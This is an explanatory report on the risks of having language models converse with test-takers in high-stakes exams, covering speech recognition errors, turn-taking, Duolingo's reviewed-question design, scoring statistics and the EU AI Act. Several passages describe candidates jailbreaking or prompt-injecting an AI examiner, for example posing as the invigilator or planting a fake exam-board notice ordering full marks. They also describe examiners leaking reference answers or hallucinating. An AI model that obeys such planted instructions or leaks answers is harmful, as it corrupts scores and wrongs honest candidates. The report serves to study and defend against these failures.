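# Risks of letting language models converse with test-takers in high-stakes exams

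## How an AI conversation partner works in an exam, and what can fail

Some exams are conversations. In a university oral exam, the speaking part of a language test, or a job interview, an examiner asks a question, listens, and chooses the next question based on the answer. Large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a text plausibly, can now do this work. A live AI interlocutor is a language model that talks with the test-taker during the test, as examiner or conversation partner.

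The main attraction is that an AI saves examiners' time. A human examiner sees one candidate at a time, and Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, cite a report of twenty hours spent examining forty students in one exam week. The main worry is about high-stakes assessment, meaning tests whose results decide something important for the test-taker, such as admission, a visa, a licence or a job. In 2023 Caines, Benedetto and colleagues, in *On the application of Large Language Models for language teaching and assessment*, advised developers to begin with low-stakes uses that keep a human in the loop, though they were writing mostly about essay scoring. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) reports that by December 2025 students at New York University were sitting a final exam in which a voice AI asked the questions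 and other models graded the answers.

Candidates may persuade an AI conversation partner to help them. It may also make things up or lose track of the conversation, and then a candidate's score does not reflect what they can do.

### One turn of an exam

Suppose an AI examiner asks a university applicant how she would combine her studies with a job, and she says she would work fifteen hours a week.

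The software first has to detect when the test-taker has finished speaking. It usually waits for a set length of silence, but people also fall silent when they are thinking. In the New York exam, the voice platform waited five seconds and then interrupted to ask whether the student was still there. Ipeirotis and Rizakos raised the limit to fifteen seconds, but the interruptions continued, and they now plan to use thirty.

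Next, speech recognition turns the sound into text. If it writes "fifty" when the applicant said "fifteen", every later step works with "fifty". *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, explains that in the usual arrangement, a cascade of separate programs, the language model receives only this transcript. It therefore cannot notice when the transcript differs from what the applicant said. Speech-to-speech models avoid this bottleneck by taking in the audio directly, but they produce no transcript, so anyone who wants a written record has to make one from the audio afterwards.

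The language model then reads one long text containing the developer's instructions (what role to play, what to ask, what never to reveal), material about the task, the conversation so far and the new answer. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text x LLM x Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (2025) describes Zara, a commercial AI job interviewer that also works from the skills in the job description and any questions the employer has supplied. Training teaches a model to obey the instructions and only respond to the rest, but the model does not always keep the two apart, so test-takers can sometimes manipulate it through their answers.

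A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its training or instructions forbid. The applicant would be attempting one if she claimed to be the invigilator, said the exam was over and asked what a perfect answer would have contained. A prompt injection is text or speech, supplied as content, that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, she might end her answer with a sentence that sounds like a notice from the exam board and orders full marks. Challen and Zilles tested their typed exam with language models playing students, which tried a version of this using fake system tags and messages made to look as if they came from another participant. The two ideas overlap because everything a candidate says reaches the model as content. The difference matters most for grading, because a model that only reads the finished transcript never talks with the candidate. She cannot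 pressure it over several turns, but it will still read any instruction she planted in her answers.

Two further faults can occur when the model composes its reply. The first is hallucination, where the model invents content or contradicts its sources or its own earlier statements. For example, the examiner might say that the applicant mentioned a hospital job when she did not. She must then correct the examiner or play along, and the exam isn't meant to test either skill. The second is answer leakage, where the model reveals some or all of the answer it is meant to elicit. In an exam on the Turing test, the question "How do the judge, the human and the machine communicate?" reveals who takes part. Less striking faults can also put candidates at a disadvantage. The New York examiner often asked several questions in one turn, and when students asked it to repeat a question, it tended to rephrase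 it, which sometimes changed the meaning.

Finally, speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. Speech recognition, the language model and synthesis each add some delay. This hardly matters in a typed exam, but in a spoken one the applicant may take the pause as a cue to continue and start talking just as the reply begins. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026), a study of language learners, summarizes earlier research showing that AI speaking partners take longer turns than people do, respond at unusual moments, and lack the small "mm-hm" signals that show a listener is following.

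A dialogue breakdown occurs when the conversation can no longer continue sensibly, for example because the examiner misheard an answer. If the examiner asks how anyone could study alongside a fifty-hour job, and the confused applicant replies that she never planned to, the two can spend the rest of their time discussing a job that does not exist. Litman, Strik and Lim (2018), in *Speech Technologies and the Assessment of Second Language Speaking*, suggest that the number and severity of breakdowns could itself measure a learner's ability. This works only if the scorer can tell whether the examiner or the test-taker caused each one, which is often unclear from a transcript alone.

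The record of the turn then goes to scoring. In a cascade, the transcript is the obvious record to score, so a recognition error both misdirects the conversation and gets recorded as something the applicant said. After their first round of exams, Ipeirotis and Rizakos added a live transcript to the student's screen, which lets students spot such errors and rephrase immediately.

### Interlocutor, evaluator and scorer

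A human examiner talks to the candidate, keeps track of what she has shown so far, and gives the mark. Software can divide this work among three components. An interlocutor talks to the candidate. A hidden evaluator compares each answer with the marking criteria and determines where the conversation should go next. A scorer produces the official grade.

Challen and Zilles built their exam around this division. After each message from the student, the evaluator reviews the whole conversation, updates its ratings and sends the interlocutor short guidance, such as to ask for more detail or to move on. Only the evaluator has the reference answers and the criteria, so at least in principle, a student can't coax the answer out of the interlocutor.

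The weak point is the guidance the evaluator gives the interlocutor. When Challen and Zilles later tried a simulated student who knew everything but volunteered only one fact per question, the evaluator kept probing, and its guidance began to include terms from the reference answer. This matters because their criteria depend on scaffolding, the help in an examiner's questions that makes an answer easier to give. A student who describes the set-up of the Turing test after a general question earns full credit for that point, but one who needs to be asked who takes part earns only partial credit. If the evaluator passes hints to the interlocutor and then overlooks them when grading, the student gets credit for knowledge that the hints supplied.

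In Challen and Zilles's first version, the evaluator also produced the grade, building it up turn by turn. They now plan to use those running ratings only for steering, and to base the official grade on a fresh reading of the complete transcript. The New York exam already separated grading from the conversation, with three models scoring each transcript after the student had finished. With this separation, an interlocutor that goes off course leaves evidence for a scorer that took no part in the conversation, although that scorer can still be wrong.

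### How freely the interlocutor may speak

How much an interlocutor can leak or invent depends on who wrote its words and when. With a fixed script, every candidate hears the same prompts in the same order, whatever they say. Candidates therefore can't jailbreak the interlocutor, but they can't converse with it either. Duolingo, the company behind a widely used online English test, describes such tasks as a sequence of monologues.

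For a long time, the only way to automate anything closer to a conversation was to write out its branches by hand. A spoken dialogue system is software that recognises speech, selects a reply and speaks it. Litman and colleagues describe the classic design as a chain of five components: a speech recogniser, a component that extracts the meaning of the words, a dialogue manager that selects the next step, a component that puts that step into words, and a speech synthesiser. In its simplest form, the dialogue manager is a finite state machine, in which each state corresponds to something the system says and rules determine which answer leads to which state. Their example imitates the opening of the speaking test in IELTS, an international English exam. The system asks about the candidate's occupation, reduces her reply to "job = student", and moves to the state in which it asks what she studies.

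More elaborate versions tracked several possible interpretations of an answer. After a candidate said "I'm at a university", the system might assign a 75% probability to her being a student, 20% to her working there and 5% to it having misunderstood her, then use her later answers to choose between them.

Developers had to foresee all of this. They wrote the branches, collected answers from trial speakers, turned keywords from those answers into matching rules, and then started again for the next topic. *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task* (2024), an article by Duolingo researchers, notes that studies of branching conversations in assessment typically used two to four distinct tasks. A large test needs a constant supply of new tasks, or candidates will tell others about the old ones. The resulting systems were also fragile. In *The Development and Evaluation of Interactional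 Competence Elicitor for Oral Language Assessments*, Chukharev-Hudilainen and Ockey (2021) judged their system, which discussed a set topic with the test-taker, robust in 90% of its turns.

A language model can replace all three middle components without keyword lists, and the developer can decide how much freedom to give it. In one design, selection from reviewed questions, the model only chooses the next question from a bank that people have checked. It may choose badly, for example because it misread an answer, but it cannot say anything unreviewed. If a model also scores the answers, a test-taker can still try to manipulate the score with a prompt injection.

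Under open generation, the model composes its words during the test, so nobody can review them beforehand. The New York examiner and Zara both work this way. The examiner can ask about a decision in a student's own project, which no question bank could anticipate, but every fault in the turn described above can also occur. The Duolingo article lists jailbreaking and hallucination among the reasons for avoiding open generation in a listening task.

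### What high stakes add

A chatbot that helps people practise for an exam can be useful despite all these faults. They matter more in the exam itself, partly because scores have to be comparable. Duolingo says a score must mean the same thing whichever questions the candidate received. When questions come from a fixed bank, item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate question difficulty separately from test-takers' ability, can correct for some candidates getting harder questions. But it needs many people's answers to the same question. Those answers don't exist for a question that a model made up for one candidate, or for the version of a question that came with an accidental hint.

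Test developers use "construct" to mean the ability they want to measure, and "construct-irrelevant variance" to mean differences in scores that come from anything else. A noisy line, an interruption in mid-thought or an examiner who insists on a fifty-hour job could all cause such differences. Human examiners cause many of them too. Challen and Zilles cite research on a British clinical exam for doctors in which examiner strictness alone changed about one in twenty-five pass-or-fail results. An AI examiner could therefore err fairly often and still be an improvement, as long as its errors do not systematically favour people who know how to cause them.

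When a visa or a licence is at stake, some candidates will look for ways to cause such failures. Challen and Zilles used their system in a class of eleven, where participation was voluntary and the grades did not count, and the students' conversations stayed on task. Those students had nothing to gain by misusing the system, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how candidates would act in an admissions test.

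A candidate who fails may appeal, and the institution then has to show her more than a score. Challen and Zilles keep the transcript, the evaluator's ratings after every turn and the guidance it sent, so that an instructor can retrace how a grade was reached. In New York, two students asked for a new grade, and neither got one because each deduction came with the transcript passage that prompted it. This works as long as both sides accept the transcript. If a student claims that the machine misheard her, the audio is needed to resolve the dispute. The New York students had to record themselves during the exam, partly as a backup.

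### From one turn to 100,000 exams

A fault that looks negligible in a demonstration can affect many people in a large test. The simulated conversation in the Duolingo English Test has six to eight questions, according to Duolingo's *Test Update*. If each of eight turns had a 0.1% chance of a serious failure, all eight would go well in about 99.2% of exams (0.999 to the eighth power). The other 0.8%, or about 800 in every 100,000 exams, would contain at least one failure.

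The share of exams with at least one faulty turn is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of failure per turn and n is the number of turns, so longer conversations are more likely to contain a fault. In their second semester, the New York exams averaged 84 messages, or roughly 42 examiner turns. At a failure rate of 0.1% per turn, about 4% of such exams would contain a faulty turn. The system of Chukharev-Hudilainen and Ockey was not robust in 10% of turns. At that rate, 57% of eight-turn exams would contain a faulty turn, though many of the system's faults may have been too slight to change a score. To limit faults to ten in every 100,000 eight-turn exams, the failure chance per turn would have to be about one in 80,000. Showing that a rate is this low takes a lot of testing, since 3,000 turns without a failure are only just enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below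 0.1%.

Real faults cluster in some exams, although the formula treats every turn as independent, with the same odds of failure for everyone. In the first New York semester, 31% of the examiner's question turns contained more than one question, but in the worst exam the figure was 85%, which would almost never happen if turns were independent. Recognition errors presumably cluster too, since a speaker keeps the same accent and microphone throughout. Clustering means that faults affect fewer people but affect each of them more severely. 100,000 exams of eight turns would still contain 800 failed turns, but if these came eight to an exam, 100 candidates would have no usable conversation at all. As long as the average rate holds, ordinary faults can affect at most about 800 exams.

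Manipulation breaks the assumption more seriously, because the average rate does not hold. A trick that fools one human examiner may well fail on the next, but every session with the same model and instructions has the same weakness, and candidates talk to each other. If 100,000 candidates take the exam and 5% of them learn a form of words that works half the time, 2,500 exams are compromised, even if the rate looked good in trials before the trick spread.

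Candidates can exploit a flaw in an AI examiner without a clever trick. The New York examiner had instructions to pick one of eight case studies at random, but in the first week it picked the same one in six exams out of seven. Ipeirotis and Rizakos point out that a student who noticed could have tipped off the next. Once developers learn of such a flaw, they can fix it for everyone at once. But the candidates who benefited have no reason to report it, and by the time developers find out, those candidates' scores may already have secured them a place.

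## What test developers have chosen and what the rules require

The Duolingo English Test, which universities use mainly for admissions, contains two simulated conversations. In both, people have reviewed everything the software can say to the candidate. Duolingo has published its reasons for this restriction and enough detail about how it built the two tasks for readers to judge its drawbacks.

### A conversation written in advance

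In Interactive Listening, the candidate plays a student talking to a professor or a fellow student. An animated character speaks, the candidate picks the best reply from a written list, and the character continues. After five or six exchanges, the candidate writes a short summary. If she picks a wrong reply, the software shows her the right one and continues as if she had chosen it. Everyone who gets a particular conversation therefore hears the same lines, whatever they answer.

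In *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task*, Duolingo's researchers explain why they didn't let a model answer candidates directly. They worried about jailbreaks and hallucinations, and that the quality of the model's replies would vary because nobody could check them before the candidate heard them. They knew of methods for keeping a model consistent, but thought them imperfect and likely to add other risks. They also wanted to control social tone, because people speak differently to a professor than to a friend.

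The researchers' production records give some idea of how much repair a model's conversations needed, though the researchers did not build a live version and count its failures. They began with 130 short situations, such as asking for advice, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, add details to each. The resulting scenarios clustered around a few academic subjects, so the researchers had the model rewrite many of them for neglected subjects. The model then wrote nearly 125,000 conversations from almost 18,000 scenarios. The researchers took the wrong answer options from other conversations and used software to filter out any that a language model rated as too plausible.

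Reviewers examined a sample of 900 conversations with their answer options. They discarded 175 that would have taken more than twenty minutes to repair, and in the rest they corrected logical inconsistencies, jargon and questions that required specialist knowledge. In the end, 713 passed all the checks. The reviewers also found faults in the synthetic speech, such as stress on the wrong word, in 15% of the character's turns.

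About one conversation in five was therefore not worth saving, even after automatic filtering. This is little evidence of the error rate of current models, which are far better than GPT-3, and some conversations may have been rejected for bad answer options rather than bad dialogue. The time needed for checking is the more lasting lesson. Six or seven people spent about an hour in total on each conversation. A developer can spend that long on a conversation that hundreds of candidates will take, but nobody can spend an hour checking a reply while the candidate waits for it.

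Review also affects difficulty. Some of Duolingo's reviewers edited nearly twice as much as others, and the heavy editors tended to produce easier questions. The effect accounted for only about 2% of the variation in difficulty, and a developer can measure it before the questions count toward scores. Duolingo piloted the 713 conversations for fifteen days in its free practice test, collecting an average of 464 sessions for each.

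The pilot also tested an assumption behind the scoring. Most statistical models for combining answers assume that among people of equal ability, success on one question doesn't predict success on the next. Turns in a conversation could easily violate this, because they share a topic and the software reveals the right answer after each one. After controlling for overall score, the correlation between pairs of questions averaged 0.13, and only 3.6% of pairs exceeded 0.3, a common warning level. So each turn mostly provided new evidence. The pilot ran in a practice test, so it can't show how well the task resists cheating.

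A branching script would have given candidates more influence over the conversation, but writing the branches by hand would have been laborious. Because the test adapts to each candidate, all the branches at each turn would also have to be about equally difficult and informative. That is hard to arrange if one reply leads to a talk about deadlines and another to a dispute over a grade. Every branch would need its own pilot data, and the researchers expected to discard many conversations because at least one branch measured poorly.

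### Letting the answer choose the next question

Interactive Listening is safe partly because the candidate only picks from a list. In Interactive Speaking, which has counted towards scores since July 2025, she answers aloud in her own words. An animated character asks six to eight questions, and she has 35 seconds to record each answer, with no time to prepare. The questions usually cover two topics, with three or four on each (Duolingo, 2025).

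Here too, the model did its writing before the test. According to Duolingo's launch announcement, linguists designed hundreds of topics, and the company used models such as GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, to draft the questions and a rubric for each one listing the key ideas a full answer should cover. People reviewed all of this material. During the test, software transcribes each answer, works out which key ideas it covered, and selects the next question. This fits the previous section's definition of selection from reviewed questions.

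Suppose the character asks the candidate about a skill she would like to learn, and the rubric covers the skill, a reason for learning it and a plan. If she has already explained her reasons at length, the software can skip that question and ask how she would find a teacher. If she speaks very well, it can ask a harder question, such as whether schools should teach the skill to everyone.

The rubric also affects the score. The number of key ideas the candidate covers determines her mark for task completion, which the scoring system combines with measures of fluency, grammar, vocabulary, pronunciation and coherence. The other three speaking tasks are monologues, so a candidate whose conversation goes wrong still has three chances to show how well she speaks.

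The programme for a 2026 webinar from eAA, a digital assessment association that gave the task an award, includes the presenter's claim that the task is the first fully adaptive AI speaking interview in a large high-stakes test without a human examiner. "Interview" is a fair word for it because, according to the manual, candidates don't start turns or ask questions.

### Making different conversations comparable

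Two candidates may now get different questions, and one set may be harder. Duolingo corrects for this with item response theory. The simplest version gives each candidate an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, on the same scale, and sets the probability of success at 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). A candidate with θ = 1 succeeds on a question of difficulty 1 half the time, and on a question of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time. So a success rate of 50% on the harder questions and one of 73% on the easier ones indicate the same ability. Answers here can earn partial credit, which requires a more elaborate formula based on the same logic.

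The theory also helps the software choose questions. After each response in the adaptive parts of the test, the software updates its estimate of the candidate's ability by averaging over all possible ability levels, giving more weight to those that fit the responses so far. It then uses that estimate to pick the next question. A question near the candidate's level is the most informative, because she could plausibly do well or badly on it.

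Duolingo's researchers published a study of the method in the journal *Language Testing* in 2026. According to Duolingo's summary, scores were more stable when people repeated the task if they were calculated with item response theory rather than conventional scoring, which treats every question as equally hard. The gain was equivalent to making the test about 31% longer, or adding roughly two questions to a conversation of six to eight.

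A standard formula converts such a gain into a change in reliability. If a test has reliability r, making it k times as long raises this to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With k = 1.31, a correlation of 0.80 between two sittings would rise to 0.84. The 0.80 is only an illustration, as the company's summary doesn't give the actual correlations. This improvement is worth having, especially as it takes no extra time for candidates, but it wouldn't make an unreliable test reliable.

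Stable scores can still be wrong. If speech recognition mishears a candidate's accent in the same way on both days, she gets the same low score twice, and the reliability figure is high. Comparisons with human judgement are more informative. Duolingo reports in the launch announcement that scores from the new task agreed with IELTS speaking scores slightly better than scores from its monologue tasks did. Its researchers also had experts judge which key ideas an answer had covered, and found that the AI agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

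The manual contains a larger comparison, covering 1,922 test sessions. Automated speaking scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human rating, while two humans rating the same response correlated at 0.85. This comparison slightly favors the software, because some of the human averages cover two responses, and an average is less noisy than a single rating. A correlation also wouldn't show whether the software marked everyone too harshly by the same amount. The figures cover only the scoring of answers, not whether the software asked sensible follow-up questions.

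All of this evidence comes from the company that sells the test. Peer review gives some reassurance about the method. The evidence would be more convincing if outside researchers recruited people with a wide range of accents, gave them the task, and compared the software's reading of each answer with what the person said.

### What selection leaves unsolved

If a model only selects from reviewed replies, candidates won't receive unreviewed wording, but the model can still misinterpret what a candidate says, even when all its replies read normally.

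Suppose the candidate in the example above gives a good reason for learning the skill, but speech recognition garbles it. The software registers the reason as missing, and the character asks for it. She must then either repeat herself or find a second reason, and she may also lose marks for task completion on the first answer. A reader of the transcript would see a sensible question after an incomplete answer. Selecting a reply can therefore hide a fault that a freely generated reply might expose, for example by repeating the misheard word.

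Item response theory doesn't fix this, because it corrects for the difficulty of the question but takes the answer as given. Adaptive selection can make the problem worse. If an error lowers a strong speaker's ability estimate, she gets easier questions, which provide little information about how strong she is. Under the simple formula, candidates with abilities of 2 and 3 succeed about 95% and 98% of the time on a question of difficulty −1, compared with about 50% and 73% on a question of difficulty 2. She can recover over several more questions, but the conversation has only six to eight.

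Prompt injection also remains possible if a language model checks answers against the rubric. A more ordinary threat is that people memorize the questions. If a bank held 500 topics and a website leaked 100 of them, a candidate who had prepared all 100 and drew two topics at random would have about a 36% chance of getting at least one she had prepared. Freely generated questions are harder to leak. Duolingo guards against leaks by producing so much material that two test sessions are unlikely to share any of it.

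Candidates can also no longer show some of what applied linguists call "interactional competence", the ability to build a conversation together with someone else. It includes changing the subject, taking the floor at the right moment and repairing misunderstandings. In Interactive Speaking, the candidate can't ask what a word means or say that she meant something else, so a student who is excellent at clearing up confusion in a seminar can't demonstrate that skill.

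How much this matters depends on how well simpler tasks predict the missing skills. *What scores from monologic speaking tests can(not) tell us about interactional competence* describes an experiment in which 150 people took the six monologue tasks of an older version of TOEFL, a rival English test, and then a separate test of interactional competence, half of it dialogue. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.76, so they shared about 58% of their variance. Measurement error explains some of the rest, but monologues probably also miss part of interactional competence. Interactive Speaking may miss less, since Duolingo found that its language was more conversational than that of a monologue task, but sounding conversational is easier than handling a misunderstanding.

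The company is now researching follow-ups that ask for clarification or elaboration, according to the eAA programme. These would make the task more like a conversation. They would also depend more on the software's interpretation of an answer, because it would have to identify what was unclear.

### The IELTS position and other large tests

IELTS, whose speaking test is an interview with a human examiner, is more cautious. In an article on conversational AI, it draws on an experiment by Karatay and Xu in which GPT-4o led a discussion modelled on part of the IELTS interview. IELTS acknowledges that the system drew out a wide range of interaction and helped distinguish stronger speakers from weaker ones. But it says such systems vary in their responses and sometimes help the candidate too much, which makes them hard to standardize. It concludes that they can't yet serve as fair examiners, and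 considers older rule-based dialogue systems more practical for high-stakes tests in the short term.

The objection that a chatbot may help test-takers is strong. Chatbots are trained to be useful, and a useful conversation partner supplies the word someone is searching for, which leaks the answer in an exam. The objection that chatbots vary is a weaker argument for human examiners, because they vary too.

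IELTS lists scalability among the strengths of rule-based systems, whereas Duolingo's researchers rejected them as too hard to scale. Both can be right, because a finished dialogue can serve many more candidates with little extra work, but each new dialogue takes as much labour as the last. Duolingo combines model-written questions, human review and automatic selection to try to keep the control of a rule-based system without writing each dialogue by hand.

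Other large tests are less interactive. ETS redesigned its TOEFL test in January 2026 to include a simulated interview, but the interviewer is a recording that asks the same questions whatever the candidate says. Pearson's PTE Academic also has candidates respond to recorded prompts. Candidates cannot manipulate a recorded interlocutor, but these formats do not test whether a candidate can keep a conversation going with someone who reacts to her.

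Each provider's position suits its business. Duolingo sells a cheap test that people take at home at any hour, which would be very hard to staff with live examiners. IELTS has a large network of examiners, and its human interview sets it apart from its competitors. ETS published *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, a comparison of its own test with Duolingo's based on public documents and sample questions. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but readers should expect Duolingo to emphasize the cost of interviews and IELTS to emphasize what machines fail to assess.

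Academics are also divided. Researchers argued both sides at a language-testing conference in Bangkok in 2025, and the written version, *Can an AI agent replace human examiners in high-stakes interactive speaking tests?*, calls the question contentious. *Human or Machine?*, a July 2026 study that compared a language model with a human discussion partner, said the use of such models in speaking assessment was still at an early stage.

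### Professional standards

The main professional code in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three associations of researchers and psychologists last revised in 2014. Under it, testers should follow standardized procedures and treat candidates comparably. For a written exam, this mostly means giving everyone the same instructions and time. Candidates can't all get the same questions in an adaptive conversation, so the developer has to argue that they were treated comparably in some other sense.

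Duolingo argues that the same decision process selects everyone's questions and that the scoring then adjusts for their difficulty. This seems reasonable as long as the process works equally well for everyone. If it misrecognizes some accents more often than others, candidates are treated unequally even though the procedure is the same. Fairness is harder to show with an open-ended examiner, because the developer can show that every candidate's examiner had the same instructions, but not that it gave each candidate the same amount of help.

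The 2014 code offers little direct guidance on letting language models converse with test-takers. Burstein (2025), in *The Duolingo English Test Responsible AI Standards*, points out that the only responsible AI topic it covers is the automated scoring of essays. Its general demands for evidence still apply. Burstein and LaFlair list several kinds of evidence the code recommends, including evidence about the mental processes candidates use to respond. For a conversation, that would mean checking that a hesitant answer reflects weak English and not surprise at an odd follow-up question.

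Companies have begun to write their own rules. Duolingo first published its standards in 2023, and Burstein's document is the third version. It sets goals for validity and reliability, fairness, privacy and security, and accountability and transparency. The company commits to having people evaluate AI-written questions, comparing automated scores with human ratings, and looking for bias against particular groups. An outside computer scientist helped draft the first version, and the document remains open to public comment.

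The company set these standards for itself, and a disclaimer states that they aren't legally binding and that actual practice may differ from them at any given time. They also fit conversations imperfectly. The validity goals cover AI that writes questions, estimates their difficulty or scores answers, but there is no separate goal for AI that chooses the next question. The goal on appeals concerns candidates suspected of cheating, rather than those who believe the software misheard them.

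### The EU AI Act and exam regulators

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates binding duties. It classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to decide on admission to education, evaluate learning outcomes, or assess job applicants. A speaking test that produces an automated score for university admission very probably qualifies, as does an AI job interviewer that rates candidates.

The case is less clear for a system that only asks the questions and leaves all scoring to people. The Act exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision. A provider might claim this exemption, but the claim looks weak because a system that hints, interrupts or mishears can change the answers that people score.

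Three of the duties bear directly on conversation, and the first is accuracy and robustness. Providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it, and must protect the system against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to alter its output. A candidate who tries a jailbreak or a prompt injection fits that description well. The Act sets no maximum failure rate, so it leaves open whether one bad turn in a thousand is acceptable.

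Second, a high-risk system must automatically log events while it runs, and the institution using it must generally keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The logs help a candidate who appeals if they include the audio of her answers.

The third is human oversight, which means people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Duolingo reviews questions before the test, so that review can't catch a misinterpretation of a particular answer. Nobody can watch 100,000 conversations live either. A provider would probably need a way to flag suspicious sessions, and a person with the authority to discard a score or offer a new test.

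These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Test providers therefore have until December 2027 to meet the Act's requirements.

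Exam regulators have so far concentrated on marking. Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, said in 2024 that AI must not be the sole marker of a student's work, because its rules require human judgement. An exam board could meet that requirement by having a person mark the transcript of a student's conversation with an AI examiner. The marker would then be judging answers to questions that no person had chosen, and might be unable to tell if the AI had misheard an answer.

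## Where conversations break down in experiments with human speakers

Several research groups have had language learners talk to an AI under conditions resembling a speaking test, and most have also had the same learners talk to a person for comparison. The conversations rarely broke down completely. Most of the problems were smaller ones of timing and attention, which can change a score even when the recording sounds normal.

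### A discussion led by GPT-4o

Karatay and Xu's GPT-4o experiment simulated Part 3 of the IELTS speaking test, in which the examiner and candidate discuss general questions related to an earlier topic. Both work at Cambridge University Press and Assessment, a co-owner of IELTS. A TOEFL Resources blog post on the experiment, *ai powered interlocutors for ielts maybe*, points out that the AI only held the conversation; trained people marked the recordings.

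According to IELTS, the system got candidates at every level to develop topics and take turns. Measures of their interaction were also more consistent, perhaps because examiners mark better when they don't also have to run the conversation. A test could get that benefit without AI by having one person talk to the candidate and another mark the recording.

Many participants were comfortable with how the system understood them and followed up on their answers. But they complained that its rigid turn-taking led it to interrupt them, and that it rarely said things like "yeah" or "right" while they spoke. It also had no face or gestures to show that it was following. IELTS compares these conversations to a standardized interview. It also cites a 2024 study by Dombi and colleagues, which found that people put more effort into the social side of opening and closing a conversation when their partner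 was human.

An examiner's failure to acknowledge answers can affect a score even if every question is sensible. Suppose an applicant explains why she wants to work while studying and hears nothing back. She can't tell whether the examiner has understood, so she may stop early or repeat herself. A rater then hears a thin or repetitive answer and can't know that a nod would have prevented it.

### Interviews and role-plays with InteLLA

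*InteLLA* (Saeki, Takatsu and colleagues, 2024) describes in much more detail a system developed in Japan, in which an animated character interviews the learner over a video call. OpenAI's GPT writes what the character says, keeping to topics that language specialists prepared.

In the first experiment, 152 university students each discussed four topics with the system for 15 to 20 minutes. As they spoke, the software estimated their level on the six-step European scale, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (close to a native speaker), and picked topics at or slightly above that level. Three trained raters also scored the recordings. The software matched the level the raters agreed on for 125 students and was one level off for the other 27. That is good agreement, but a single level can decide whether an applicant is admitted.

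Saeki and colleagues also report agreement as quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and that penalizes large disagreements most. The software scored 0.929 against the raters' agreed verdict, while the raters scored between 0.800 and 0.835 against each other. The raters had settled their differences by discussion, which made the verdict less noisy than any one person's rating, so the software's higher score doesn't mean it rated better than they did.

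The system deliberately raised the difficulty to find the point where a speaker could no longer continue or answer adequately, which Saeki and colleagues call a "linguistic breakdown". The raters saw one in every A1 and A2 recording, but in only 42.9% of recordings at B2 and 20.9% at C1. One explanation is that advanced speakers talk their way around gaps in their English. The researchers accept that the system could also be better at finding those speakers' limits.

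It is hard to tell whether a conversation broke down because the candidate reached the limits of their language ability or because of something the machine said. The usual signs of a language problem are hesitation, stumbling, rephrasing or silence, but a candidate may show all of these after a baffling reply from the machine.

For the second experiment, 75 students did one role-play with the system and another with one of five experienced tutors, a week apart, with the order balanced across students. Four tutors then rated recordings from 66 of them for how well they managed turns and topics. To allow for harsh and lenient raters, the researchers used a many-facet Rasch model, an extension of the item response theory described in the previous section. In its usual form, the model is

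log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − s − d − tₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability of receiving level k, θ is the student's ability, s is the rater's severity, d is the criterion's difficulty, and tₖ is the height of the step from one level to the next. A low mark from a severe rater therefore counts less against the student than the same mark from a lenient one.

The reliability of the ratings was 0.771 for role-plays with the system and 0.767 for those with tutors, so raters could tell students apart about equally well in both. But a student might still get different marks with each partner, because two tests can each rank people consistently but in different orders.

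Eguchi, Takizawa and colleagues (2025), in *Human- versus artificial intelligence-delivered roleplay tasks for assessing interactional competence*, examined 24 role-plays turn by turn, apparently from the same set of recordings. The partners understood each other in both conditions, and students responded to what the AI had said. But the timing differed markedly, with more overlapping speech and more gaps between turns when the partner was the AI. The raters may have made allowances for the AI, but an automated scorer that counts pauses and overlaps would do so only if designed to.

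Besides *Human or Machine?*, the journal *Language Testing* published two more papers on such systems in July 2026. *Evaluating the Validity of a Spoken Dialog System-Mediated Role-Play Test* covers role-plays that test language for specific purposes. *I Feel Like Talking With a Friend* explores systems meant to give emotional support. Such a system might supply the missing acknowledgements, but if it reassures struggling speakers, it could also start to help them with their answers.

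### Cutting off slow speakers

InteLLA's designers trained a model to judge from the speaker's words, tone of voice and gaze whether a turn is over, so that the system would not interrupt people who had paused to think. The grammar shows that a candidate who stops after "Students in my country often work because" has more to say, but it gives no clue when she has finished one sentence and is preparing the next.

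Software that mistakes pauses for the end of an answer will interrupt hesitant speakers more often, even if it treats every pause alike. Suppose it wrongly starts speaking at 2% of pauses. A fluent speaker who pauses twice in an answer has a 4% chance of being cut off at least once, while a hesitant speaker who pauses ten times has an 18% chance. The hesitant speaker is therefore more likely to lose the end of her answer, including any reason or example that would have earned a better mark.

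*What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* contains the most detailed measurements of timing. For the study, 78 university students of German in Belgium and the United States played a spot-the-difference game in late 2025, once with a classmate and once with gpt-realtime, an OpenAI speech-to-speech model. The partners had slightly different pictures of a haunted house and had to find the differences by talking.

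Students took an average of 66.5 turns in nearly 13 minutes with a classmate, and 22.2 turns in about 10 minutes with the AI. Their turns with the AI were longer, at 18 words compared with 12, but the AI did most of the talking, even though the researchers had told it to keep its turns to one or two sentences. Students spoke for 37% of the session with the AI, compared with 48% with a classmate. Multiplying these shares by the average session lengths gives under four minutes of student speech with the AI and about six with a classmate.

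Raters have less evidence for a score when they hear less speech. By the test-length formula in the previous section, a reliability of 0.80 would fall to about 0.71 if a test collected only 61% as much equally informative speech. A real exam could make up for this by running longer, but only if the developer noticed that the examiner was using up the candidate's speaking time.

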